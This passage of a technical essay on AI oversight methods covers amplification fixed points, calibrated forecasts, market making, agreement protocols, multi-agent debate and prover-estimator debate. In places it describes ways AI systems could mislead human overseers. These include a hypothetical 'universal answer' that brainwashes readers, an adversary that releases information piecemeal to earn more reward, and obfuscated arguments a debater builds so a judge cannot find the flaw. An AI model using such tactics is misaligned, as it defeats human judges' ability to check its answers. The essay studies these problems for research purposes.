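People answer differently on different days, and F changes during training. Christiano and colleagues have to keep updating their model of the human because the human responds to answers from an assistant that is still changing. Their training was stable in practice, but the theorem covers only a fixed F. Any copying error in a round also leaves a gap that later rounds may not remove.

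Almost any rule contracts under a strange enough measure of distance. Conrad describes a theorem that provides such a measure for any rule with exactly one fixed point, as long as repeating the rule never creates another. Doubling a number qualifies, so there is a measure of distance in which 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on converge to 0. A proof of contraction is therefore useful to the council only if the distance is something like the difference between two scores. Written advice has no obvious measure, since adding the word "not" barely changes the text but reverses its meaning.

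Premise 3 is the hardest to defend. The questions that most need amplification are those where a person's own view adds little and the answer depends entirely on the sub-answers. In the task of tracking an item through 63 shuffles, one wrong sub-answer makes the whole answer wrong, and a person who kept 20% of the weight on a hunch would only make the result worse. Some rules for combining sub-answers even magnify changes in them. If a reviewer gives the plan 1 when the drought score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, a rise in that score from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the verdict from 0 to 1, a change fifty times as large.

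The shuffling task still settles because its chain of questions ends, and after six rounds nothing in the book depends on the starting guesses. Conrad proves more generally that if some fixed number of rounds taken together is a contraction, the process has one fixed point and reaches it from any start, even if a single round is not a contraction. In the shuffling task, the six rounds together have a contraction factor of 0. The question "Are these tariffs fair?" may have neither a guaranteed end to its chain of questions nor a reliable anchor in the person's own view.

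Premise 3 also requires one q for all questions and all books, which is a stronger condition than every round bringing any two books closer. For example, the rule that turns a score x into x/(1 + x) brings any two different scores closer together, and from a start of 1 it gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, towards 0. After 100 rounds the score is 1/101 and the last change is 1/10,100, so the distance left is a hundred times the last change, and that ratio keeps growing. For scores between 0 and 1, a theorem by Michael Edelstein still guarantees convergence in such cases, but, as Conrad notes, its proof gives no estimate of the rate. If we know only that rounds never push two books further apart, there may not be a unique fixed point. *Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and Applications* gives the example of the rule that returns every number unchanged, which is what the reviewer does by repeating the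 machine's reply.

Finally, someone has to estimate q. The council could change a sub-answer by 0.10 and measure how far the reviewer's score moves. If it moves by 0.08, q is at least 0.8. But q is the largest such ratio over every question and every possible book, so experiments can show that q is too high but can't show that it is low enough. The difference between a q of 0.9 and 0.99 would be hard to detect in people, yet it determines whether a last change of 0.01 means the verdict is close to the fixed point.

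### Cycles, averages and rival fixed points

If F doesn't contract, the rounds may still settle into a repeating cycle. If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many possible answers and finitely many books. If F also never varies, some book must eventually recur, and the same sequence of books then repeats forever. A fixed point is a cycle of one book.

This guarantee is weaker than it may appear. For example, suppose a book answers twenty yes-or-no questions, all with "no" at first. In each round the first answer flips, and any other answer flips if all the answers before it in the list are "yes". The books then follow the order of binary counting, so all 1,048,576 possible books appear before any repeats. The answer to question 20 stays "no" for more than half a million rounds before it changes.

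Language models show much shorter cycles. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The models tended to alternate between two groups of similar wordings rather than wander or settle on one wording. On a scale where 1 means that every text exactly repeats the one from two rounds earlier, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama3-70B scored 0.60. Switching between four models or four prompts did not break the pattern. The models also became more confident in their output over the rounds, so growing confidence did not indicate a fixed point. However, the alternating wordings usually meant about the same thing, so a score extracted from the texts might not have cycled.

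A verdict can also cycle, as it does when everyone reverses the reply they receive. Averaging successive rounds stops the cycling. Suppose the new score is half the old score plus half of F's output. When F reverses the score, any starting score v becomes v/2 + (1 − v)/2 = 0.5 after one round. Averaging also works for any other rule on a single score whose output never changes by more than its input does. The averaged rule then never gives a lower output for a higher input, so the scores keep moving in one direction until they settle. Any score that the averaged rule leaves unchanged is also a fixed point of F, so averaging adds no new fixed points. But a score halfway between "yes" and "no" may be useless to a council that has to vote, and averaging doesn't help to choose between several fixed points.

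A sensible rule can have several fixed points. Suppose each copy of the reviewer asks three independent copies from the round before whether to approve the plan and follows the majority. If each copy says "yes" with probability p, the majority says "yes" with probability 3p² − 2p³. This rule has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1, and first guesses just above and just below 0.5 lead to opposite final verdicts. Starting from 0.56, the probability goes to 0.59, 0.63, 0.69, 0.78, 0.87 and 0.96, and continues towards 1. Starting from 0.44, it goes to 0.41, 0.37, 0.31, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.04, and continues towards 0.

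The changes grow near the start (0.03, then 0.04, then 0.06), so this rule is not a contraction. Above 0.9, however, it contracts with a factor of 0.54 and never takes the probability back below 0.9. So we can bound the final verdict partway through the run, once the probability passes 0.9.

A commenter on paulfchristiano's definition of HCH suggested a more sinister fixed point, a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. A book full of universal answers and an ordinary fixed point would stay the same distance apart when F is applied, so F would not contract over all books. Nobody can prove that it does without first showing that no such answer exists. It is more realistic to prove contraction for a limited set of books, and to show that the process starts inside that set and never leaves it.

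### Convergence to the learners' own bias

A process that is guaranteed to converge can still converge to the wrong answer. In the model where people keep some weight on their own view, the final verdict is a weighted average of everyone's views. If everyone in the tree rates reservoirs 0.1 too highly, the final verdict is therefore 0.1 too high for every q below 1.

Research on how languages pass between generations provides a sharper case. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains in which each learner hears some sentences from the previous one. The learner works out how probable each language is, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and produces sentences for the next learner. All learners share a prior, meaning the probabilities they give to the languages before hearing anything. Griffiths and Kalish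 proved that the chance of a late learner speaking a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard. (The chain must be able to move between all the languages.)

To see why the prior is a fixed point, suppose one learner's language is drawn at random from it. Each combination of language and sentences then occurs exactly as often as the next learner assumes, so the next learner's language is also a random draw from the prior.

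Suppose there are two languages, A with a prior of 0.8 and B with a prior of 0.2, and each learner hears a single word, which fits the speaker's language with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule then gives a 0.374 chance that a B speaker's pupil learns A, and a 0.094 chance of the reverse. If the first teacher speaks B, the chance that the learner speaks A is 0.37 in the first generation, 0.57 in the second, 0.77 in the fifth and 0.80 in the tenth. The distance to 0.8 shrinks each time by a factor of 1 − 0.374 − 0.094 = 0.532. So this process has a unique limit, a known rate and valid early bounds, but the limit does not depend on the first teacher's language. Clearer evidence only slows the approach to that limit. If the word fits with probability 0.99, it takes 71 generations instead of 7 to come within 0.01 of it.

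The limit also depends on how learners choose a language. If each learner adopts the most probable language instead of picking at random, A and B each end up with half the learners when words fit 90% of the time. When words fit 70% of the time, everyone speaks A from the first generation on. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) presents a method for telling whether a language model chooses at random or deterministically, which matters to researchers who use such chains to uncover a model's prior.

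People show the same drift. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang describe how the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people redraw a picture of an owl from memory, each copying the last person's drawing. After twenty copies, it was clearly a cat. In a later experiment, the first person saw points scattered around a descending line, and after nine rounds of redrawing the line was rising.

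Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran a similar chain with two language models of seven billion parameters. In each of ten generations, they trained the same base model on text from the generation before. They measured how regularly the form of the sentences matched their meaning. When the chain started from ordinary text, one model's score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31. When it started from artificially regular text, the score went from 0.52 to 0.54 and then to 0.33. Extrapolating from the first three generations would therefore have given the wrong direction. The similar endpoints fit the theory, but they don't establish a common limit, because the score in the chain that started from ordinary text was still falling when the experiment stopped.

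Guo and colleagues also tried filtering the text between generations. Keeping a random 70% made no difference, and the final score was 0.33. Keeping the 70% that scored highest on tests such as question answering held the score at 0.48. The tests added information about quality that the chain could not produce by itself.

Chains can also preserve what the first teacher knew if later learners get more evidence. Chazelle and Wang prove that the number of examples need only grow with the logarithm of the learner's position in the chain. For language B in the two-language example, their formula gives 34 words for the first learner, 62 for the hundredth and 120 for the millionth. These amounts give at least a 95% chance that no learner in the endless chain switches to A. *Iterated Learning in Dynamic Social Networks* (Chazelle and Wang, 2019) shows that learners who keep receiving noisy signals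 from the truth itself eventually agree on it, though they converge more slowly than a contraction would. Learners in better-connected networks take longer.

Amplification differs from a pure chain of this kind because it consults the human again in every round. This protects the final verdict against drifting towards the model's bias, as long as the human contributes real information about the question. A meter reading provides such information about the leak in a water main, but the human's contribution on the fairness of the tariffs is a judgment. If that judgment is biased, consulting the same human again will not reveal the bias.

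### Does HCH reach arbitrarily good answers?

Researchers disagree about where the fixed point would lie. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a neural network that plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to directly produce the first one's state after 100 steps, runs the second network for another 200 steps and repeats the process. If the original network has a ceiling, the result has the same ceiling, because nothing outside it indicates whether the moves are getting better. AlphaGo avoided this problem because the rules of the game determine who won. Yudkowsky concludes that amplification works only if whatever it amplifies can already become very smart in the limit.

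Christiano agrees that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he argues that people, even those with only a short time each, will eventually converge to good enough answers to the questions we face.

Yudkowsky doubts this for people who live for one day and can learn algebra in that time. He asks how they could together invent an optimisation method that requires advanced calculus. They might do it by carrying out the steps of a program that none of them understands. But then their good intentions would not influence what the program does, just as a clerk who manipulates Chinese characters by rule cannot use them to order the food he likes. Yudkowsky grants that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things.

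Christiano agrees that well-meaning people could end up running a harmful search of this kind, and says amplification works only if it can add ability without such a search. He thinks the disagreement is about whether people can split up intellectual work, and wants to settle it by experiment. In *Prize for probable problems*, he invites arguments against his own approach and lists obstacles that "might totally kill" it, including the possibility that amplification cannot handle some important parts of thinking.

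A proof of contraction would not settle this dispute, because Yudkowsky's Go network might converge quickly and still play badly, and his one-day workers might reach a stable answer no better than their first. Evidence from tasks like the 63 shuffles doesn't settle it either, because the decomposition in those tasks is known in advance and guarantees the right answer. It is still an open question whether people can find such decompositions for problems that nobody has solved.

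According to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, the quality of the limit depends on which people are in the tree and what policy they follow. The paper expresses the hope that all the optimisation will come from these people, and not from answers that spread because they tend to get repeated. paulfchristiano sees a tension between safety and ability, because a guarded human makes the system weaker but also more likely to serve that human's interests. In the model with weights, a guarded reviewer has a low q. At q = 0.1, a report from the assistants can move the reviewer's score by at most 0.1, whether it is persuasive but false or correctly warns that the dam will fail.

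## Early verdicts as forecasts of the final verdict

If the council can prove neither that its reviewer is monotone nor that each round contracts, it has no interval that is certain to contain the final verdict, but it can still ask someone to forecast that verdict. For simplicity, let the final verdict on the water plan be either yes or no. After each stage, a forecaster states a probability p that it will be yes. A forecast of 0.56 means that the process is slightly more likely than not to end in approval, whereas a reviewer's score of 0.56 means that the plan is slightly better than acceptable.

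A forecaster is *calibrated* if 70% of the verdicts forecast at 0.7 turn out to be yes, and likewise for every other number. The results below require this to hold whatever the earlier forecasts were. A forecaster who expects to say 0.8 after the next round should therefore say 0.8 now. The forecast can still rise or fall, but its average value after the next round, given everything known now, equals its present value. A sequence with this property is called a *martingale*.

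### How far a calibrated forecast can move

Suppose the forecast is 0.7 and the next round will move it to 0.8 or 0.6 with equal probability. We can measure the remaining uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the forecast. This is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 at p = 0 or 1. The uncertainty is 0.21 now and will be either 0.16 or 0.24 after the round, which averages 0.20. The round therefore removes 0.01 of uncertainty on average, which equals the square of the 0.1 change in the forecast.

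The two numbers always match. If p′ is the next forecast, its average is p, so

average of (p′ − p)² = average of p′² − p² = p(1 − p) − average of p′(1 − p′).

Uncertainty can't fall below 0, so the expected total of the squared movements over a run of any length is at most p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. For a forecast that starts at 0.7, this limit is 0.21. A round with a typical movement of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so there can be at most 21 such rounds on average. A limit below 21 would be wrong, because a forecast that moves up or down by exactly 0.1 with equal probability takes 21 rounds on average to get from 0.7 to 0 or 1.

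*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) uses this equality to test statistically whether people update their beliefs rationally. In the debate between Alice and Bob, the judge's score went from 0.7 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. The squared movements add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.41, about twice the budget. The budget is an average, so a single debate can exceed it even if the judge's scores are calibrated. But if the squared movements added up to 0.41 on average across many debates that started at 0.7, the scores could not be calibrated forecasts of the final verdict.

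The budget doesn't require movement to be spread evenly. A commenter on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* imagines someone who gives a 50% chance to a catastrophe that is equally likely to strike at any time in the next ten years. Each quiet week lowers the forecast by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the forecast moves sharply only if the catastrophe happens. So a calibrated forecast may still move sharply after a long calm stretch.

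The second result limits the chance of a reversal. Suppose the forecast is 0.95, so the final verdict has a 0.05 chance of being no. Let h be the chance that the forecast ever falls to 0.5 or below. Whenever that happens, the verdict has at least an even chance of being no, so h × 0.5 can't be more than 0.05, and h is at most 0.10. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.02 for a forecast of 0.99 and 0.60 for a forecast of 0.7. This is an instance of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. *Proof of Ville's inequality* (Ramdas, 2018) states it in general form.

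Both results describe averages over many runs, whereas an early bound applies to each individual verdict. If the council acts on 1,000 forecasts of 0.95, it should expect about 50 of the plans to end in rejection and at most 100 of the forecasts ever to fall to 0.5. It can't tell in advance which plans these will be.

The results also fail if the forecaster forgets information. Suppose half of all final verdicts are yes, and a forecaster knows the final verdict at odd stages but has forgotten it at even ones. The forecasts are 1 or 0 at odd stages and 0.5 at even stages. They are calibrated at each stage, but they never stop changing by 0.5 from one stage to the next. Something similar could happen in amplification if a retrained model loses information that the previous version had.

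### Training a model to predict where a person will end up

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI researcher Evan Hubinger proposes to train a forecaster of this kind. The proposal uses a human H and two models, a predictor M and an adversary Adv. For a yes-or-no question, training goes like this:

1. M states the probability that H will answer yes at the end of the procedure.
2. Adv produces an argument meant to make H think something as different as possible from what M predicted.
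3. M reads the argument and makes a new prediction. These steps repeat until M's predictions stop changing or the allotted number of steps runs out.
4. H considers all the arguments and states a final belief. Training rewards M for predicting this belief at every step, and Adv for how far each argument moved M's next prediction.

After training, users discard Adv and put their questions to M alone. Suppose M's first prediction for the water plan is 0.70. Adv's first argument is that the contract for the pipeline's water lapses in year eight, and M's prediction drops to 0.40. Adv then cites a clause that allows the council to renew the contract, and the prediction rises to 0.55. If the reviewer also ends at 0.55, training pushes M to predict 0.55 at the start, before Adv has made either argument.

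Hubinger compares M to a market maker who sets the price of a bet, and Adv to a trader who can change the odds after buying. A stable price suggests no trader has an argument left that would move it. M would then predict what H would believe after hearing every possible argument, which Hubinger calls "a sort of reflective equilibrium". This requires Adv to optimize only for its next move, because an Adv that planned ahead could earn more by releasing its information in small pieces.

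M is trained on the last stage that someone ran, not on the final verdict. Hubinger acknowledges that the debate has a limited number of steps, but argues that if it always runs until M converges, no single further argument should change M's prediction much. Arguments that work only in combination could still change it, and an Adv rewarded one step at a time may have no incentive to present the first half of a two-part argument.

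A commenter on the proposal objects that the person may have to read far more than in a debate. In the earlier example of leak figures for 1,024 zones, if the reviewer can add only two numbers at a time, a debate needs only ten splits to expose a false total. In market making, the reviewer has no reason to trust Adv's subtotals and must do all 1,023 additions. Adv could instead cite M's own predictions for each half of the city, but then the reviewer has to trust M on questions they can't check.

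Researchers have done little to test the proposal so far. Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, had existing language models play the roles but did not implement the training steps. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) develops a version in which prices reflect the trading models' current collective belief, rather than what a person would believe after hearing every argument.

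### How many messages two honest Bayesians need

A person and an AI could also tell each other their estimates until they agree. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians (reasoners who update their probabilities by Bayes' rule) can't "agree to disagree" if they share a prior. Once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the estimates must be equal. Aumann didn't establish how long the conversation would take.

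The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), answers that question for a simple exchange. Alice states her estimate of some quantity between 0 and 1, Bob updates and states his, Alice updates in turn, and so on. After at most

1/(δε²)

messages, they reach a point where the chance that their estimates differ by more than ε is at most δ. If ε and δ are both 1/4, that is 64 messages. If both are 0.1, it is 1,000. The limit doesn't depend on how much either of them knows.

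The proof uses almost the same accounting as the movement budget. As long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message adds more than δε² to the average squared estimate. That average can't exceed 1, so the number of such messages is limited. Knowing the shared prior estimate tightens this limit. If the prior is 0.7, the average square starts at 0.49 or more and can't exceed 0.7, so it can rise by at most 0.21. With ε = δ = 0.1, 210 messages are then enough to bring the estimates within 0.1 of each other with probability above 0.9.

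Alice and Bob have to be honest and start from the same prior. The probability δ is also measured by that prior, so strictly speaking the theorem shows that both of them *expect* to agree when the conversation starts, though real opponents rarely expect to. Aaronson also notes that in some cases the two could nearly agree for any number of messages and then disagree violently after the next one.

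Agreement also doesn't mean that Alice and Bob have found the answer. Suppose a dam is safe in only one of two valleys. Alice knows which valley has sound rock, and Bob knows which valley the builders will use. Neither has any idea of the other's fact, so both put the chance of a safe dam at 0.5. They agree at once, and repeating 0.5 will never change anything, but they could settle the question by pooling what they know. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) treats reaching the pooled answer as a condition beyond agreement. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says that one question Aaronson left open is when the agreed estimate is approximately correct.

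Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment itself as an agreement problem. The later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), considers N people and AI agents who must agree within ε on M objectives, with a total failure probability of at most δ. Each objective depends on which of at most D possible states the world is in. The agents need not share a prior. Nayebi proves that they can reach agreement within a number of messages of the order of

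MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For one person, one AI and one objective, this is on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²). The D term comes from constructing a common prior, and it can be enormous. If the state of the world consists of ten yes-or-no facts, D is 1,024, and with thirty facts it is more than a billion. Aaronson's limit has no such term because his agents start with a common prior.

Nayebi also proves that in some cases, with N agents and M objectives, every method of communicating needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. Going from two agents to twenty multiplies this minimum by 100, and doubling the number of objectives doubles it. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small set of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode every value.

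These bounds describe an idealised model in which the agents have unlimited computing power and everyone knows what each of the others would know in every possible state of the world. Nayebi also analyses agents with limited computing power, who estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. For two such agents with a common prior, one objective and a tolerance of 1/2, the estimated number of calls to basic subroutines has about 19 trillion digits. That figure is an upper limit for one particular procedure, and a better one might need far fewer calls. Even so, the council can't use Aaronson's 64 messages to estimate how long its reviewer would have to talk to a real AI system.

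### Nobody observes the final verdict

A weather forecaster can learn to be calibrated by checking each forecast against the next day's weather. The final verdict on the water plan never arrives, so nobody can count how often forecasts of 0.95 come true. Every use of the martingale bounds therefore depends on finding another way to calibrate the forecasts.

The obvious substitute for the final verdict is the verdict at a somewhat later stage. The council could record a forecast after stage three, run the process to stage six and compare the two. With enough plans, this would show whether the forecasts are calibrated to the stage-six verdicts. But if a fraction r of the verdicts forecast at 0.95 reverse between stage six and the end, we know only that the share ending in yes lies between 0.95 − r and 0.95 + r (or 1, if that is smaller). Running the process to stage twelve would reveal the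 reversals up to that point, but not later ones.

An early verdict can also predict the final one merely because the models rarely change their positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three language models debate 50 opinion questions on political and social issues. The models expressed much more disagreement when told to be hostile, but this rarely changed their positions. Depending on the committee, a model's last choice matched its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Someone who always forecast "no change" would have been right that often without knowing how the models would respond to better arguments.

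Forecasts can also be checked without a verdict, because if they are calibrated, nobody can predict the direction of the next change from the current forecast. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) measure how far language models break this rule. They plot each change in belief against the belief before it and take the slope of the best-fitting straight line. For a calibrated reasoner, the slope would be 0 on average. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further relative to low ones, which they call belief entrenchment.

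The experiments covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three kinds of instructions and three kinds of question. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step on its own. On forecasting questions, higher scores were associated with less accurate predictions. This test can detect some bad forecasters, but passing it doesn't show that a forecaster is good. A forecaster who says 0.5 about every plan at every stage never makes a predictable change and so passes perfectly, even if every plan is eventually approved.

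The council could also test the forecaster on questions with known answers, such as old engineering disputes that later events settled. A forecaster who is overconfident about those questions deserves little trust on others. But the results are hard to carry over to questions of value. In step-by-step reasoning, He and colleagues found an average slope of 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on questions from a forum where people invite others to change their views. With a slope of 0.103, a belief of 0.9 rises by about 0.05 more per step of reasoning than a belief of 0.4 does. A council that checked only the forecasting questions would have found a slope about a third as large as the one on the forum questions.

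Another problem with testing forecasts against known answers is that this measures how well they predict the truth, while the council wants to predict the process's final verdict. If everyone in the tree of consultations overrates reservoirs, a forecaster who learned from what happened to real reservoirs will mispredict the tree's final verdict. The council might then be better off with the forecaster's answer than with the final verdict, but the forecast is no longer evidence of what that verdict would be.

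### When debate leaves average accuracy unchanged

Martingales also appear in research on *multi-agent debate*, where several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Unlike the debates between Alice and Bob, multi-agent debate usually has no judge or assigned sides, and a majority vote often decides the result. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models each agent as an urn that holds some weight for each possible answer. The agent picks an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight, and then adds one unit to an answer's weight each time it sees that answer.

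Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each answers correctly with probability 0.6. Each agent then sees all five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight every time it appears. On average, three of the five are right in the first round, so the weights become 6 and 4, and the probability is still 0.6. If four are right, it rises to 0.7, and if only one is right, it falls to 0.4. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's probability of being right is a martingale whenever that probability equals the average among the agents whose answers it sees, so debate can change the group's accuracy but doesn't improve it on average.

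Their experiments fit this pattern. The average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost flat over several rounds. When five copies of Qwen2.5-7B voted without debate, the vote's accuracy averaged 76.9% across seven tests. When they all read one another's answers before voting, it was 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. Votes can get worse even if individual accuracy stays the same, because agents that copy each other start to make the same mistakes.

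This martingale property differs from calibration. Choi and colleagues show that the probability of giving the *correct* answer doesn't change on average. In a calibrated forecast, the probability of *yes* stays the same on average, but the average probability given to the correct answer has to rise whenever the forecast moves. For example, if we count the final verdict as correct, the forecast that goes from 0.7 to 0.8 or 0.6 starts with an average probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on the correct answer. After the round, the average is 0.68 if the forecast rises and 0.52 if it falls, or 0.60 overall. So if agents keep changing their beliefs while their accuracy stays flat, the changes are noise and the beliefs are not calibrated forecasts of the correct answer.

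Agents can do better if correct answers have more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues locked in every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, which raised accuracy after five rounds from 50% to 68% on a formal logic test, but this requires someone who already knows the answers. When agents instead tended to keep or adopt the majority's answer, accuracy after five rounds averaged about 75% across all seven tests, below the simple vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that accuracy drifts upwards if agents attach confidence scores that tend to be higher for correct answers, and *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar drift from training agents to criticise answers well. Both need a signal connected to the truth, which is hard to find for questions such as whether a tariff is fair.

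The result also depends on the model of debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents it alongside another proof, which treats debate as inference about a hidden concept and gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote. Choi and colleagues suggest that their analysis extends to open-ended tasks if similar answers count as the same, and they found little change in the quality of news summaries over three rounds. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) disagrees, because creative tasks have no fixed list of answers and a judge scores the quality of the work on a continuous scale. The proof that debate is neutral then no longer applies, so debate may improve or worsen the work.

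## Debate: how far small errors can overturn a conclusion

In the debate about leaking water mains, Bob could expose a false total in ten steps because he always knew which half of the city had the false figure. In other debates, Bob may be certain that Alice's conclusion is false but not know which of her sub-claims is wrong. The debate can then run for a long time without exposing a mistake, and the judge's opinion during it is a poor guide to the verdict that a complete check would give.

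### Flaws that neither side can find

In the usual example, Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two primes with about 300 digits each. She and her opponent, Bob, can both run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that a number is composite without finding its factors, so both know that she is wrong. Alice argues that the number has no factor in the lower half of the range where one could lie, and none in the upper half. One of these claims is false, and Bob has to choose which to challenge.

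If Bob could choose the correct half every time, he would find the factor after about 1,000 halvings, but RSA encryption relies on factoring the number being too hard. If he picks the wrong half even once, the rest of the debate concerns a true claim and Alice wins. His chance of guessing right 1,000 times in a row is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update*. They encountered the problem while testing debate with human judges and debaters, and they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. To construct one, a debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater asserts the sub-claim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats this with many other sub-claims. If the answer is wrong, about five of every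 ten such sub-claims are false on average, but the debaters may not know which ones.

Two honest arguments can look the same to a judge even when only one is correct. Suppose one has a million correct steps and the other has a million steps with a single fatal error. A judge who checks 1,000 steps of the flawed argument at random will miss the error 99.9% of the time. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to favour the right side. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checking would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it takes many errors to overturn it. They also believed that many important decisions can't rest on arguments that meet this condition.

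### How much a conclusion magnifies errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how robust an argument is with a number called ρ (rho). The argument's conclusion follows from yes-or-no answers to its sub-claims by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε under any corruption of the correct answers that leaves each one individually wrong with probability at most ε.

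Suppose 90 studies examine whether the reservoir will fill in dry decades. Of these, 60 correctly find that it will, and the council accepts the majority's finding. Errors would overturn the conclusion only if they changed the findings of at least 15 of the 60, because 45 out of 90 is not a majority. Now suppose the 60 studies rely on four rain gauges, with 15 studies to each gauge. Each gauge is faulty with probability 0.001, and two are never faulty at once. Each of the 60 studies is then wrong with probability 0.001, but any one faulty gauge is enough to overturn the conclusion, and the probability of that is 0.004. So ρ is at least 4.

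No other arrangement of errors makes the conclusion more likely to fail. If each study is wrong with probability at most ε, the average number of wrong studies among the 60 is at most 60ε. The conclusion fails only when at least 15 are wrong, so it fails with probability at most 60ε/15 = 4ε. If only 50 of 99 studies are in favour, a single wrong one overturns the majority, and the same calculation gives ρ = 50. An argument that needs all q of its sub-claims to be true has ρ = q.

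If a conclusion can be overturned, ρ is at least 1. Take any set of sub-claims whose reversal would reverse the conclusion, and suppose they all rely on one gauge that is faulty with probability ε. Each sub-claim is then wrong with probability at most ε, and the conclusion is wrong with probability exactly ε.

Many witnesses are usually more reliable than one when they err independently. If each of the 60 studies had its own gauge and the gauges failed independently with probability 0.001, the chance of 15 failures would be about 5 × 10⁻³². But a dishonest opponent may choose the errors, so the definition of ρ has to allow for errors that occur together. The first version of the paper, in 2025, defined stability by limiting the error in each sub-claim *given the answers to the earlier ones*, which excludes 15 studies that always fail together. This led to a mistake in the main theorem, which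 Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed. The revision of July 2026 uses the definition given here.

The corrected ρ equals *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from research on how much of an input a program has to read. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) traces it to work by Tal in 2013. A block of sub-claims is sensitive if reversing all its answers reverses the conclusion. ρ is the largest total weight that can be assigned to the sensitive blocks if the blocks containing any one sub-claim weigh at most 1 in total. In the reservoir example, the studies on each of the four gauges form a block of weight 1, so ρ is 4.

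*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) also describes the reverse calculation, which puts weights on the sub-claims. The calculation finds the smallest total weight that still gives every sensitive block a weight of at least 1. Here each of the 60 studies gets 1/15, and the total is again 4. The two calculations always give the same total, and the weights on the sub-claims are useful for deciding what to check.

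### Deeper arguments magnify errors further

Suppose each study rests on 90 surveys in the same way, and each survey on 90 readings. Each level multiplies the possible error by up to ρ, so an argument of depth d satisfies

error in the conclusion ≤ ρᵈ × error at the bottom.

If each reading is wrong with probability at most 0.001 and ρ is 4, the limit on the probability of error is 0.004 for a survey, 0.016 for a study and 0.064 for the conclusion. Two more levels would raise it to 1.024, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Keeping the error in the conclusion below 0.1 at depth ten would require the judge's error rate on the bottom claims to be below about one in ten million.

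A contraction brings verdicts closer with every round because its factor is below 1. Since ρ is never below 1, depth alone never shrinks the error, but splitting a claim may produce smaller questions that are easier to judge. With ρ = 4, an extra level improves the guarantee only if it cuts the judge's error rate by more than a factor of four.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, and Bob is an estimator who only gives probabilities:

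1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob states the probability of yes. A random draw with that probability produces an answer, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim, which may depend on the answers to the earlier ones. Random draws turn these into answers, and the agreed rule combines them into a result for the current claim.
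4. Alice gains, on average, if Bob's new probabilities disagree with his old one in the direction she named. She loses if they disagree in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat. At the bottom, a person judges the claim directly, and Alice's reward depends on how Bob's probability compares with that judgment.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round.

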